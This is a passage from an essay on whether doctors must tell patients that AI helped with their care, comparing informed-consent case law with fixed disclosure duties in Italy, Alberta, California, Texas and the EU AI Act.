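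The UK Supreme Court abandoned the professional standard for warnings about risk. It said judges cannot decide whether a risk is material from percentages alone, because its significance also depends on how it would affect the patient's life and what the alternatives are. It also said doctors cannot meet the duty by "bombarding the patient with technical information" or routinely demanding a signature, so a paragraph about algorithms in a consent form would be a poor way to comply.

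The second part of the test could help some patients who don't know to ask about AI. Suppose a patient tells her doctor that she distrusts medical software because a program once missed her sister's cancer. She doesn't ask whether the clinic uses any because she assumes it doesn't. Under the Australian and British test, her remark could be enough to make the software's role significant, even if most patients wouldn't care. This is close to the version of the expectation-based test that depends on what the individual patient expects.

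However, both courts were discussing the risks of treatment, so she would also have to persuade a judge that relying on the software created such a risk. Justice Gaudron's separate opinion in *Rogers* would make this easier. In Gaudron's view, the duty covers at least any information relevant to a decision that carries a real and foreseeable risk. How a doctor reached a diagnosis could well be relevant to a decision about risky surgery.

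British law still leaves doctors to decide which alternative treatments are reasonable enough to mention to a patient. The UK Supreme Court considered this question in *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023). Neil McCulloch had gone into hospital twice with chest pains. The cardiologist did not discuss anti-inflammatory drugs with him, because he had no pain when she saw him and it was unclear whether he had pericarditis, an inflammation around the heart. He died of a cardiac arrest the day after his second discharge. His family argued that a court should decide for itself which treatments were reasonable.

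The UK Supreme Court disagreed. A doctor does not have to mention a treatment she considers unreasonable if a responsible body of medical opinion supports her, even if other responsible doctors would offer it. But she must tell the patient about every option she considers reasonable, with the material risks of each.

This could limit a British patient's argument for disclosure of AI. The patient might say that diagnosis without the software was an alternative worth knowing about. If responsible doctors come to regard unaided diagnosis as inferior, the doctor could reply that it was no longer a reasonable alternative. The patient would then have to argue that the software itself brought a material risk.

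### Facts about the doctor

These cases all concern a treatment's risks or alternatives, whereas AI's role is a fact about how the doctor reached a recommendation. American courts have sometimes treated facts about doctors as material, and Cohen examines whether those decisions could extend to AI.

In *Johnson v. Kokemoor*, decided by the Supreme Court of Wisconsin in 1996, surgery on a brain aneurysm left a patient quadriplegic. She had asked the surgeon beforehand about his experience, and he said he had done dozens of comparable operations, but hers was a more difficult kind than those he had handled. The court held that a reasonable person would have considered his limited experience material. Cohen finds it hard to tell from the opinion whether the patient would have won if she had not asked about it.

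Iowa's Supreme Court allowed a similar argument in 2018 about a surgeon with no experience of a complicated heart procedure. But Cohen, citing a survey by the legal scholar Nadia Sawicki, reports that a large majority of courts do not require doctors to disclose their experience or qualifications. These courts hold that only information about the procedure is material.

Even if more courts followed *Kokemoor*, it would be an awkward precedent for AI. The surgeon's inexperience mattered because it made the operation more dangerous. Cohen suggests that, "if one squints hard enough", a doctor who needs AI to perform at a specialist's level is like an unqualified doctor. But if the software does bring the doctor up to that level, the patient doesn't face the kind of extra danger that made the surgeon's inexperience material.

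Two cases about unfamiliar equipment look more promising. A Connecticut appeals court held in 2005 that a dental patient would want to know that the dentist did not know her equipment well and that the office was not ready for business. In a 2012 Utah case, a hospital moved a badly injured child using a portable ventilator that was there for a sales demonstration. The ventilator failed and the child died soon afterwards. The Utah appeals court held that a hospital should have its own duty to obtain informed consent when it authorises unfamiliar equipment.

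Cohen notes that the Utah decision has had little influence, but its reasoning could apply to a hospital that adopts an AI system without testing it properly on its own patients. That duty to disclose would presumably end once the staff had learned how the system performed, while a patient's expectation of a human decision-maker might last much longer.

*Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (California Supreme Court, 1990) comes closest to AI because it concerns influences on a doctor's judgement. A doctor removed a patient's spleen without revealing that he planned to develop a cell line from it. The court held that doctors must disclose personal research or financial interests unrelated to the patient's health if these may affect their medical judgement. The patient did not have to show that the surgery carried an undisclosed medical risk, because a reasonable patient would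 want to know about the conflict itself.

In the same way, a patient who does not know that AI was involved cannot judge how it affected the doctor's advice. But Cohen doubts that the two situations are alike, because a financial interest can corrupt a doctor's reasoning, while AI replaces or supplements it with a different kind. Hospitals also usually adopt AI to improve patients' care, whereas the interest in *Moore* had nothing to do with the patient's health.

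### Cohen's conclusion and its exceptions

Cohen concludes that US doctors are generally not liable under either the professional or the reasonable-patient standard for failing to tell patients that AI helped form a treatment recommendation. Doctors draw on many things they never mention, such as half-remembered lectures and the results of their last 30 patients, and he thinks a court would probably treat AI as one more of these.

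He sees a better case for liability in four situations, though he is not certain a court would agree in any of them. In the first, a patient asks about AI and gets a false answer. In the second, the software has an outsized role and starts to resemble the undisclosed substitutes who operated on Perna. The other two involve opaque systems and systems that hospitals use to save money.

Cohen tests the case of opaque AI systems by imagining a doctor who chooses treatments with a Magic 8-Ball or astrology. Any reasonable patient would want to know. A doctor who uses opaque AI cannot explain its answers either, but doctors also recommend aspirin without explaining how it works, and they rely on FDA approval to prescribe drugs without knowing the details of the trials. The Magic 8-Ball is objectionable because nobody has any reason to think it works. This suggests that doctors should have to disclose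 AI only when they lack good evidence that it is reliable. Cohen is not sure that reasonable patients would draw the line there. He also asks why a government that wants reliable AI would use the law of consent instead of simply requiring testing.

It can be hard for a doctor to know whether the evidence is good enough. *Leveraging law and ethics to promote safe and reliable AI/ML in healthcare* (Drabiak, 2022) describes how IBM's Watson system gave incorrect cancer treatment recommendations because of faulty training data. A doctor might use an opaque system for a long time before noticing such errors. Some systems also update themselves as they receive new data, so the same patient's details could produce a different recommendation later. Unlike a doctor prescribing aspirin, a doctor relying on such a system would need to know that the evidence still applied to the current version.

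The exception for saving money draws on *Moore*. Cohen imagines a hospital that adopts AI to save money after a study finds that it makes no difference to care or makes it slightly worse. The patient could then argue that something other than their health had influenced the recommendation. But courts rarely required doctors to disclose the financial incentives that insurers used to limit care, so this argument also has weak support.

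Cohen's reading of existing law still stands after the commentary of 2025 and 2026, though some of that commentary argues more strongly for disclosure. The law professor Sara Gerke read the law in much the same way in 2025. Rodriguez relies on *Canterbury* but still proposes a new rule, which would hardly be necessary if the courts already enforced a duty to disclose.

In *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools*, Michelle Mello, Danton Char and Sonnet Xu also start from the reasonable-patient standard. They argue that many patients would think differently about their care if they knew AI had guided it. If so, this weakens Cohen's comparison of AI to lectures and journal articles, since few patients would think differently about their care because those had informed it.

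### Measuring materiality

Whether patients would think differently is something researchers can study. Cohen suggests giving people descriptions of a medical decision that either mention AI or leave it out, then comparing how many accept the doctor's recommendation. Findley and co-authors propose measuring materiality as the share of patients whose consent would change if someone told them the fact in question:

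M = (patients who would decide differently if told) ÷ (all patients facing the decision)

The difference in acceptance rates that Cohen's experiment would measure is only a minimum for M. Suppose 100 patients are considering an operation, and 90 would accept if nobody mentioned AI, but only 85 would if the doctor mentioned it. The simplest explanation is that five people would change their minds, which makes M 5%. But some patients may trust software more than their doctor. If the mention led 15 of the 90 to refuse and the other 10 patients to accept, the total would still be 85, but 25 people would have changed their decision and M would be 25%.

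*Montgomery* shows why M is more useful than the size of a risk. Even when shoulder dystocia occurs, the baby's chance of being starved of oxygen is less than 0.1%. But according to McLellan, nearly every diabetic patient told about shoulder dystocia would have chosen a caesarean, so M would have been close to 100%.

M is still an imperfect guide to the law. A court would have to decide how many patients must change their minds before a fact becomes material. M also leaves out patients who attach significance to a fact without changing their decision. For example, a patient who learns that AI recommended an operation might get a second opinion and then go ahead. The fact could be material under *Canterbury* because it was significant to the patient's decision, but this patient would add nothing to M. In this respect, M is closer to *Canterbury*'s test of causation, which is whether a prudent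 patient would have refused. Under the Australian and British test, a low M would not excuse a doctor who knew that their patient cared about the fact.

The survey evidence that Mello, Char and Xu cite has the opposite problem, because it measures attitudes but doesn't show what patients would do. In one survey, 60% of US adults said they would be uncomfortable with their doctor relying on AI. In another, 63% said it was very true that they would want to know about AI in their care. Only a third trusted health systems to use AI responsibly. These answers suggest that many people attach significance to AI, but someone uncomfortable with it may still accept the treatment. Experiments that ask people to choose come closer to measuring M.

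Mello, Char and Xu developed a framework to help health care leaders and clinicians decide what to tell patients about AI tools. It sorts the tools into those that call for consent, those that call only for notice, and those that call for neither. A notice-only category makes sense if patients want to know about a tool but would seldom refuse care because of it. A strict materiality test would not require disclosure just because patients want to know.

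*Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* limits its framework to AI that works under human oversight, on the grounds that autonomous AI is rare in health care. It therefore doesn't address systems like the eye-screening program IDx-DR, one of the clearest cases for an expectation-based test. Mello has since written about another autonomous system, a pilot Utah announced in January 2026, in which an AI agent renews prescriptions for 192 drugs and doctors check its work only at the start. But patients ask for this service, so they presumably know they are dealing with AI.

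### Where the two tests disagree

The reasonable-patient test and the expectation-based test often give the same answer, because people tend to care about things that surprise them. The tests can differ when a fact is unexpected but not material.

Suppose a woman has an X-ray after falling on her wrist. She reasonably expects a radiologist to read it, but software that is as accurate as a radiologist reads it alone and correctly finds a simple fracture. She needs a cast either way, and a reasonable patient who knew all this would probably accept the cast without hesitating. The reasonable-patient test would therefore not require the doctor to mention the software, but the expectation-based test would, because software did work she expected a human to do.

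A fact can also be material even though the patient expects it. Suppose a man with prostate cancer has read that hospitals use AI to choose between surgery and monitoring, and he assumes that his hospital does too. He is right, and his doctor recommends surgery mainly because the software did. The operation could leave him incontinent or unable to have an erection. A reasonable patient might well want a second opinion before accepting those risks on software's recommendation. If so, the reasonable-patient test requires the doctor to tell him about the software's role. The expectation-based test does not require this if "expects" means "predicts", because he correctly predicted that role.

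This second example depends on the man being unsure whether AI produced the recommendation. *Canterbury* does not require doctors to disclose hazards that a patient has already discovered, or dangers such as infection that people of average sophistication know about. If he knew that AI had produced it, telling him would achieve nothing. But he could reasonably assume so and still have enough doubt that confirmation would change what he does.

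The example also depends on "expect" meaning "predict". If the patient predicted that the hospital would use AI but reasonably believed that he was owed his doctor's own judgement, the normative version of the expectation-based test would also require disclosure.

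## Fixed legal duties that apply whatever people expect

A fixed duty to disclose listed uses of AI applies without proof of what the patient believed or whether knowing about the AI would have changed the patient's mind. Italy, Alberta, California, Texas and the European Union have adopted such duties since 2024.

One attraction of a fixed legal duty is certainty. A clinic that buys software to draft letters can check whether the law covers it, write one notice and train its staff. Under the expectation-based test, the clinic would have to guess what its patients believe about who writes the letters, and might learn it had guessed wrong only when somebody sued.

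This certainty holds only within a single state, however. Tanner (2026), in *States split on regulating AI in medicine*, reports that US state legislators introduced more than 280 bills on AI in health care in the first half of 2026, and that 33 had become law in 22 states by the end of July. Brian Anderson, who runs the Coalition for Health AI, told hospitals to expect a "patchwork" for the next year or two. A hospital group that operates in several states may know what each law requires and still struggle to write one policy that satisfies them all.

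A fixed duty also protects people who know little about AI. The expectation-based test protects only reasonable expectations, and a court might judge what is reasonable by what a fairly well-informed person believes. Suppose an 85-year-old man has never heard that software can read scans, but most of his neighbours have. He needs the disclosure more than they do, yet a court could find his belief that a person read his scan unreasonable. A fixed duty covers him anyway, along with patients who have no belief about who or what reads their scans.

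The third argument is that if patients have a right to refuse AI, doctors must tell them about it beforehand, whatever they expect.

### A right to refuse AI

In 2020, the ethicists Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm proposed that patients have a right to refuse the use of AI in their care. Hatherley points out that only the strong form of this right, which covers any involvement of AI, would require doctors to disclose decision support. The weak form covers only work that a system does entirely by itself, and a human always takes part in decision support. The weak form would still require doctors to disclose a program like IDx-DR.

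Ploug and Holm base the strong form on a right to act on rational concerns about the future. They count a concern as rational if a person can give a consistent account of how society might end up in an undesirable state, and the account fits the scientific evidence and the reasonable judgement of informed people. Their examples are that AI may outmatch doctors, that a monopoly may control AI diagnosis, and that AI may take control of key institutions. A doctor who uses AI without letting the patient refuse prevents the patient from acting on such a concern.

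The patient therefore doesn't have to believe the software will harm them. Someone could accept that a program reads scans better than any radiologist and still refuse it for fear that one company will eventually read everybody's scans.

Hatherley objects that if rational concerns created a right to refuse, patients would have a right to refuse managed care, in which insurers hold down costs by controlling which doctors and treatments they pay for. People have long had rational concerns about managed care, but Hatherley thinks patients have no right to refuse it.

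The managed care counterexample works well against a right to receive care on one's own terms, but less well against a bare right to say no. A patient whose insurer will pay only for the cheaper of two drugs can refuse that drug but can't make the insurer pay for the other one. If the right to refuse AI is only a right to say no, managed care is not a counterexample, and patients would still need to know about the AI to use the right. But the right would be worth little to someone whose only local hospital uses AI for everything.

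Even a bare right to refuse would be too broad if it rested on concerns about society. A patient might have rational concerns about the company that stores the hospital's records or the one that makes its drugs, and doctors would have to mention those companies too. The patient's interest in who judges their own case would be a better basis, since it applies to a system that reads scans but not to one that stores them. But a patient who feels entitled to have a human judge their case has a normative expectation, so the right would no longer be independent of expectations.

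Hatherley's second objection is practical. If manufacturers build machine learning into X-ray, MRI and electrocardiogram machines, a hospital that honoured the strong right would have to keep a second set of equipment without it. That would take money from other patients, possibly to give worse care to those who refused AI. Ploug and Holm suggest that in such cases patients could demand less use of AI instead. Hatherley replies that this change severely weakens the rationale for the right.

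The reply seems hasty, because someone who worries about what AI will do to society can reasonably want less of it, just as someone who worries about the climate can fly less without giving up flying. The cost of avoiding AI also varies. Doing without a scanner's built-in software may mean buying another scanner, but a doctor can often ignore a separate program that recommends treatments. Hatherley's objection is a good reason to limit the strong right where alternatives are expensive, but not to reject it everywhere.

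Santangelo, De Angelis and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, propose a limit of this kind. They say doctors should respect a refusal when a clinically reasonable alternative exists, without unjustified delay or inferior care, and patients should be able to ask for a human-only assessment. This avoids most of the expense of parallel services. It also leaves doctors to decide whether a reasonable alternative exists, much as *McCulloch* leaves British doctors to decide which treatments are reasonable enough to mention.

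The weak right is easier to defend. A hospital can honour it by having a doctor take part in the decision, and the doctor can still use the software. If a local practice has nobody qualified to examine eyes, it can refer the patient to a specialist, as it presumably did before it bought the software.

### Telling patients about every use

Italy has one of the broadest disclosure duties. As Santangelo and colleagues describe Article 7 of its Law 132/2025, patients must be told whenever AI plays a part in their care. Santangelo and colleagues' own ethical standard is narrower, requiring disclosure when AI output materially shapes a diagnosis, a risk estimate or a treatment option that doctor and patient discuss. A program that only tidies up an ultrasound image would probably fall under the Italian law but not under their standard.

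This breadth could make disclosure less useful. If nearly every appointment involves some AI, hospitals may try to comply by posting a sign at the entrance, which wouldn't tell patients whether AI was used to read their scan.

Alberta's rule is as broad but requires a fuller explanation. The College of Physicians and Surgeons of Alberta, which regulates the Canadian province's doctors, set it out in *When using AI, what does a physician or physician assistant need to tell patients* (May 2026), an answer to a common question. Doctors and physician assistants must tell patients when they use AI, "even when using an AI Scribe" (software that listens to an appointment and drafts the notes). They must explain in plain language what the AI does and its benefits, risks and limitations, and get "meaningful consent where appropriate". The College doesn't explain in its answer when consent is appropriate.

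The AI scribe is a good case for testing how much more disclosure fixed duties require than the expectation-based and reasonable-patient tests. Many patients have probably never wondered who types up their notes, and few would refuse treatment because software did it, so neither test clearly requires disclosure. There are still good reasons to mention a scribe, because it listens to a private conversation and an error in its notes could mislead the next doctor. But these reasons concern privacy and accuracy, and would apply equally to a human typist who listened in.

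### California and Texas

The California Legislature's *AB-3030 Health care services* (2024) has a much narrower trigger. It applies when a health facility, clinic or doctor's office uses generative AI to produce written or spoken messages to patients about their clinical information. According to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' (2026) summary, such a message must include a disclaimer that AI generated it and instructions for contacting a human. These instructions give patients a little of what a right to refuse would, because someone who doesn't want to deal with the software can ask for a person.

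AB 3030 regulates who writes to the patient, regardless of who makes the decision. It can apply when a doctor reads a scan and software writes the letter, but not when software reads the scan and a doctor writes the letter. A patient who cares about who ruled out cancer would think the second case is the one that needs disclosure.

AB 3030 exempts administrative messages, such as bills and appointment reminders, and messages that a licensed or certified health care provider has read and reviewed. The second exemption gives clinics a good reason to check what their software writes. But if a doctor skims an AI-written explanation of a biopsy result and sends it to a patient who thinks the doctor chose the words, California does not require anyone to correct that belief.

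Much depends on what counts as review. The EU has a similar exemption from its labelling rule for AI-generated text published to inform the public. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* interprets this exemption as requiring someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgement to deliberately examine the substance of the text, not just its spelling or grammar. A California clinic that met this standard could more credibly claim that its doctors took responsibility for their messages.

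In Texas, by contrast, human review does not excuse a doctor from disclosing the use of AI. Senate Bill 1188, passed in 2025, requires practitioners who use AI for diagnosis, including for treatment recommendations based on a patient's records, to review the records the AI creates and to tell their patients that they use it. Cohen's prostate patient, whose doctor adopted a program's recommendation of surgery, would therefore have been entitled to hear about the program in Texas but not under AB 3030.

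House Bill 149, a second Texas law from 2025, requires providers to disclose any part AI plays in a health care service or treatment by the day the service begins, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency. They must do so even if the AI would be obvious to a reasonable consumer.

California added to its rules in 2026, but mainly by regulating how doctors and hospitals use decision support. The California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* records that the governor signed AB 1979 on 30 September. The California Nurses Association sponsored the bill, according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026). AB 1979 requires health care providers to take reasonable steps to ensure that a licensed professional "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgement" when decision support informs a patient's care.

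In effect, AB 1979 tries to ensure that patients get the human judgement they expect, whereas a disclosure rule would warn them that they might not. If it worked perfectly, patients would need a warning less. But a doctor can retain the ability to disagree with software without ever using it. A radiologist who has 30 seconds for each scan and accepts every suggestion may still count as having that ability, depending on how strictly courts interpret "ability".

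A companion law, SB 503, requires developers of decision support software to disclose information to the hospitals and clinics that deploy it, but not to patients. Reed Smith's *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care* explains that developers will have to disclose what kinds of data they trained the software on, how they evaluated it and what risks of bias they know of. Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027. A hospital could then know far more about its software than it does today, but AB 3030 would still not require it to tell patients that the software had helped with a diagnosis.

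### The European rule on talking to machines

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has required providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to design them so that those people are informed they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. A provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under their own name. If a hospital buys a chatbot to answer patients' questions, the duty falls on the company that supplied it, but if the hospital has one built and runs it under its own name, the duty falls on the hospital.

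The European Commission lists four conditions, all of which must hold:

- the product is an AI system;
- it is designed for a genuine two-way exchange, and does more than collect data or send automated responses;
- it communicates directly with the person, without a human intermediary;
- the person is a natural person, as opposed to a company or another machine.

The notice must be clear and come at the start of the first interaction. National authorities can impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

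These conditions exclude most of the AI that doctors use. A program that flags spots on an MRI scan shows its results to the radiologist, and the patient hears from a doctor. Lexgo's *AI & Transparency series*, a legal commentary, adds that the human's involvement must be meaningful, so a company can't avoid the duty by having an employee copy and paste a chatbot's answers. The duty might therefore apply to a clinic whose nurse pastes AI-written replies into an online chat with patients.

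Article 50(1) would probably not require disclosure when a doctor passes on an algorithm's all-clear without looking at the scan. The doctor's involvement is hardly meaningful, but a program that reads scans was never designed for a two-way exchange with patients, so it fails the second condition. The same seems true of IDx-DR, which decides by itself whether a patient needs an eye specialist but doesn't converse with anyone. Article 50(1) thus requires a notice on a chatbot that answers questions about clinic opening hours, but apparently not on IDx-DR.

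### What counts as obvious

The exception for obvious AI in Article 50(1) adds an expectation test to a fixed rule. It applies when the AI is obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect", according to the text reproduced in Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems*. A provider therefore has to judge whether such a person would realise that the system was AI.

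Article 50(1) differs from the expectation-based test when people are unsure whether they are dealing with a human. Suppose a patient opens a hospital's chat window and "Anna" says hello. The patient doesn't know whether Anna is a person and gives it little thought. Under the expectation-based test, the hospital might not have to disclose anything, because the patient doesn't expect a human. Article 50(1) requires a notice, because it isn't obvious that Anna is software. The European Commission also wants the exception for obvious cases interpreted narrowly, because it deprives people of transparency, so doubtful cases should usually require disclosure.

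The exception depends only on what people realise, not on what they think they are owed. A patient may see at once that Anna is a chatbot and still believe that a hospital ought to have a nurse answer questions about chest pain. Article 50(1) does not help that patient, who already knows the one fact it would disclose.

It also removes some of the protection that a fixed duty gives people who know little about AI. The 85-year-old man might mistake Anna for a receptionist when a reasonably well-informed person would not. The Act's preamble, which guides its interpretation, reduces this problem. Under one of its recitals, providers should consider people who are vulnerable because of age or disability if the system is also meant for them. Texas avoids the problem by requiring disclosure even when the AI is obvious, but this means telling many people what they already know. The European exception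 could also apply more often as more people assume that any chat window is a machine.

Eglovitch (2026), in *European Commission publishes guideline on transparency obligations under AI Act*, reports a medical example from the Commission's guidelines on Article 50. Under the guidelines, certain systems meant only for trained health professionals, to support diagnosis and suggest treatments, count as obviously AI to the professionals who operate them. The patient may not know that the system exists, but the patient's expectations are irrelevant because the patient does not interact with it.

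These guidelines are practical guidance, and a court could read the Act differently. The Commission approved their content on 20 July 2026, and the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) explained that they would apply only once formally adopted, after all the language versions were ready. The page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated on 5 November, now describes them as adopted and offers the translations, but the duty itself could apply before their adoption.

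### The later duties for high-risk systems

The AI Act sets separate, heavier duties for systems it classes as high-risk, which include most diagnostic software. Lawmakers have postponed these duties through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. According to Santangelo and colleagues, they now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as triage of emergency patients, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in medical devices. From those dates, hospitals will have to follow the supplier's instructions, assign competent staff to oversee each system, monitor how it performs and keep its automatic logs for at least six months.

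Most of these duties give the hospital information or restrict what it does, but one benefits patients directly. Article 26 requires organisations that use an Annex III system to make decisions about people, or to help make them, to tell those people about it. Unlike Article 50(1), this duty covers AI that a professional uses without the patient interacting with it. It does not cover systems that are high-risk only because they are medical devices. If a hospital uses software to help triage emergency patients, the Act will therefore give them a right to be told, but patients whose MRI scans are read by software will have to rely on national law, such as Italy's.

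## The case against a general duty to disclose

The rules in Italy and Alberta assume that patients should hear about every use of AI in their care. Hatherley, a philosopher at the University of Copenhagen, rejects the ethical version of this assumption, which he calls the disclosure thesis. It holds that clinicians have a moral duty to tell patients when they use a machine learning system, and are at fault if they don't. He describes this as the received view among ethicists and argues that all four arguments for it fail. The arguments are based on risk, autonomy, the right to refuse AI, and evidence about how patients would choose.

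His conclusion applies only to decision support, which he says makes up the vast majority of medical machine learning on the market, and not to systems that help deliver treatment, such as surgical robots. It is also limited to "locked" systems, which stop learning from new data once they are in use. In an interview for the AITEC Podcast's *When Your Doctor Uses AI*, he said there were many reasons to think disclosure would be good, but that he was asking about minimum standards.

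Hatherley used to hold the opposite view. In his doctoral thesis, *Data over dialogue* (2023), he agreed with Cohen that US law imposes no broad duty to disclose, but argued that clinicians have a broad ethical one. He thought Cohen had underestimated the threat to patients' autonomy.

### Fix it or withdraw it

According to the argument from risk, doctors must disclose their use of AI because it creates substantial risks, and patients are entitled to decide whether to take such risks. One supposed risk is that an attacker could alter a scan to make the software misread it, without anyone noticing. Hatherley thinks this risk is exaggerated, because people who tamper with medical data mostly want to defraud insurers, and even simple detection programs catch nearly all such tampering. Ransomware has already harmed patients by shutting down operating theatres, yet nobody asks doctors to warn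 patients about it.

Hatherley takes a second risk more seriously. Systems often perform worse in a new hospital than they did in development, and can deteriorate as the patients change. In his view, a hospital with a system that performs poorly should fix it, confine it to a narrow role or stop using it. The hospital can test the software "silently" on its own patients before letting it influence anyone's care. A doctor who relies on an unreliable system does wrong by using it, whether or not the patient is told. On the AITEC Podcast, Hatherley said that supporters of disclosure have to find problems serious enough to require a warning but not serious enough to rule out using the system, and that this "sweet spot" is hard to find.

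Doctors often have to tell patients about risks that are acceptable to take. The risk of paralysis in *Canterbury* did not make the operation unacceptable, but the D.C. Circuit still thought a patient should hear about it. Software can also carry some risk even when everyone has done their job properly, and Hatherley claims only that the available safeguards reduce errors. A better argument would be that the risk has to be compared with that of a doctor working alone. If a program makes mistakes but the doctor makes fewer with it than without it, there is little to warn the patient about.

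The third risk is bias. Many systems work better for white patients than for others. Hatherley considers it a double standard to make doctors disclose this bias when they don't have to disclose their own biases about race, sex and class, which also harm patients. Critics reply that software is worse because its reasoning is opaque and its users stop checking it. Hatherley responds with evidence of algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject algorithmic advice even when it is at least as accurate as human advice. Researchers have seen this aversion most often in experts, so doctors may be more likely to act on their own prejudices than on a program's. Neither tendency shows which kind of bias does more harm, and Hatherley said on the podcast that he had not seen a study comparing the two kinds directly.

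Bridges (2024), in *Race in the Machine*, gives a different reason to single out software. Medical AI probably encodes centuries of inequitable care for people of color, and Bridges suggests that it might be racially unjust for a country to think it unnecessary to tell them so. Hatherley would want the bias removed before the system reached any patient. But Bioethics Today's *AI, Informed Consent, and Fallacious Reasoning* points out that under-resourced hospitals often cannot screen their models properly. If nobody will fix the system, a warning may be the best protection patients can get.

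Disclosure may be poor protection against biased AI. Patients of a struggling rural hospital often have nowhere else to go, and their doctors may not know about the bias. Cohen describes a study by Obermeyer and colleagues of a program that hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The program predicted each patient's future costs as a proxy for illness, and because less is spent on Black patients' care, it underestimated how much care they needed. Cohen doubts that an average doctor or hospital could have known this in advance, and thinks regulators are better placed to find such problems before a product is sold.

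Hatherley's argument is therefore strong against a duty based on risk, but much weaker against an expectation-based test, which doesn't depend on risk. Thomas Perna, for example, did not have to show that Del Gaizo was a worse surgeon than Pirozzi.

### What disclosure leaves unexplained

Some systems' recommendations reflect particular values. IBM's Watson for Oncology prioritised treatments likely to extend a patient's life over those that would preserve its quality. DreaMed Advisor Pro recommends insulin doses to control blood sugar, but these can increase the risk of it falling dangerously low. Some patients would make these trade-offs differently. In his thesis, Hatherley concluded from similar worries that doctors must disclose both the system and the values built into it.

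In a later article, Hatherley replies that the doctor still discusses the options with the patient, who can turn down a recommendation that doesn't suit them. A textbook that puts blood sugar control first reflects the same value as the program, and doctors don't tell patients which textbooks they learned from. Doctors also differ in how sure they need to be before diagnosing an illness, and they rarely mention their threshold to patients.

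Hatherley says the threat to autonomy is negligible as long as the clinician knows what values the system contains. A doctor who doesn't know that a program ranks treatments by survival can't correct for it. Telling the patient that software was involved would not solve this problem. The doctor needs to know about the ranking, and the patient needs to hear that another treatment might give them a shorter but more comfortable life.

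The other worry about autonomy is that a doctor who relies on an opaque system can't explain why the patient has one disease rather than another. Hatherley points out that disclosure doesn't solve this problem. He argues that if the doctor can only cite the AI's output, the software has played too large a part in the decision, but he doubts this happens often. On the podcast, he suggested that a doctor could explain that the system is very accurate for similar patients.

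Disclosure is no substitute for an explanation, but a patient who knows that a program produced her diagnosis can still get a second opinion before starting treatment. Under an expectation-based test, she would learn about the program, but not that nobody can explain its answer.

### Lectures, journals and plumbers

Hatherley relies heavily on Cohen's comparison of AI to the lectures, journals and past patients that shape a doctor's advice without the doctor mentioning them. On the podcast he also compared AI to a colleague's opinion and to older decision-support software. He thinks all the arguments for disclosure suffer from a kind of "AI exceptionalism", the view that the technology is so new that existing principles no longer apply.

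Some developers and patients agree. In *Patients’, clinicians’ and developers’ perspectives and experiences of artificial intelligence*, a study of cardiac care, a developer said that patients don't necessarily need to know that a doctor got help from "either a book or the internet or another technology". A participant in *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* said that when a plumber comes to the house, he doesn't ask which tools the plumber uses.

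Defenders of an expectation-based test have a good reply to this. Patients expect their doctor to have gone to lectures, read journals and learned from earlier patients, which is much of the reason they see a doctor. They may not expect the doctor to pass on a judgement made elsewhere. The plumber's customer doesn't care about the wrench, but might care a good deal if the plumber sent somebody else. Another participant in the prostate study wanted to know about AI so that he could tell when it had influenced the doctor's own opinion.

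A lecture on lung cancer also leaves the doctor more to do than a diagnostic program does. The doctor has to apply the lecture to a particular patient's scan, whereas a program that takes in the scan and reports that there is no tumour has already done that part. A colleague's opinion is a closer comparison, because the colleague may also have looked at the scan. Doctors often ask each other for advice without telling the patient, and few patients would object. But if the doctor simply repeats what the colleague said, the case begins to resemble Cohen's example of Dr. House's junior making the diagnosis.

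Hatherley raises another challenge that is harder to answer. When his interviewers suggested that human emotion makes doctors different from software, he agreed but asked why that difference should require disclosure. A supporter of the expectation-based test can say that patients expect a human, but Hatherley could ask why that expectation binds the doctor. If the expectation is only a prediction, the best answer is the argument from deception, which depends on patients actually believing that a human is doing the work. The Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, states that patients expect messages from their healthcare team to represent genuine human judgement, but this doesn't establish that they expect the same of scans. If the expectation is normative, its defender has to show that doctors undertake to do the reasoning themselves, which is far from clear for decision support.

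### Disclosure as a shield

Hatherley also argues that a duty to disclose could make patients worse off. A hospital whose software had harmed a patient could point out that the patient knew about it and went ahead. He compares this to the terms and conditions that people accept without reading. Disclosure could also make poor systems seem acceptable, because a doctor who mentioned every use of AI would appear to have done everything the patient could ask.

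Spector-Bagdady and London (2025), in *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine*, share this worry but draw a different conclusion. They observe that patients already have to accept long forms, which they rarely read or understand, before a clinic will treat them. If a doctor has good reason to think an AI tool is faulty, they argue, getting the patient's consent doesn't make it acceptable to use. Once a hospital has established that a tool is safe, effective and fair, it should ask whether patients have a real choice about it. A patient can decide whether to talk to a mental health chatbot before a therapy appointment, so consent is appropriate there. But patients can't usually opt out of an alert in the hospital's record system that warns staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, so they depend on the hospital's standards for tools like that.

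A duty to disclose does not have to replace safety rules. Texas's Senate Bill 1188, for example, combines disclosure with a duty to check the AI's work. But disclosure could still replace safety measures in practice, as Hatherley worries. A notice costs much less than testing a system on a hospital's own patients, and a hospital that is short of money may be tempted to give the notice and skip the testing.

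Not telling patients about AI can also protect hospitals from blame. If software misses a tumour and the patient never learns that it read the scan, they are unlikely to ask whether anyone tested it. A participant in *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence* wanted to know about AI partly so that "if something goes wrong, I will know who to contact". Patients who have been told about the software can still complain if it fails, since consent, as Santangelo and colleagues stress, is not a liability waiver.

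Even so, a hospital could let bad software make a judgement, tell every patient it had done so, and still pass the expectation-based test, so separate safety rules are needed too.

### Overload, workload and sutures

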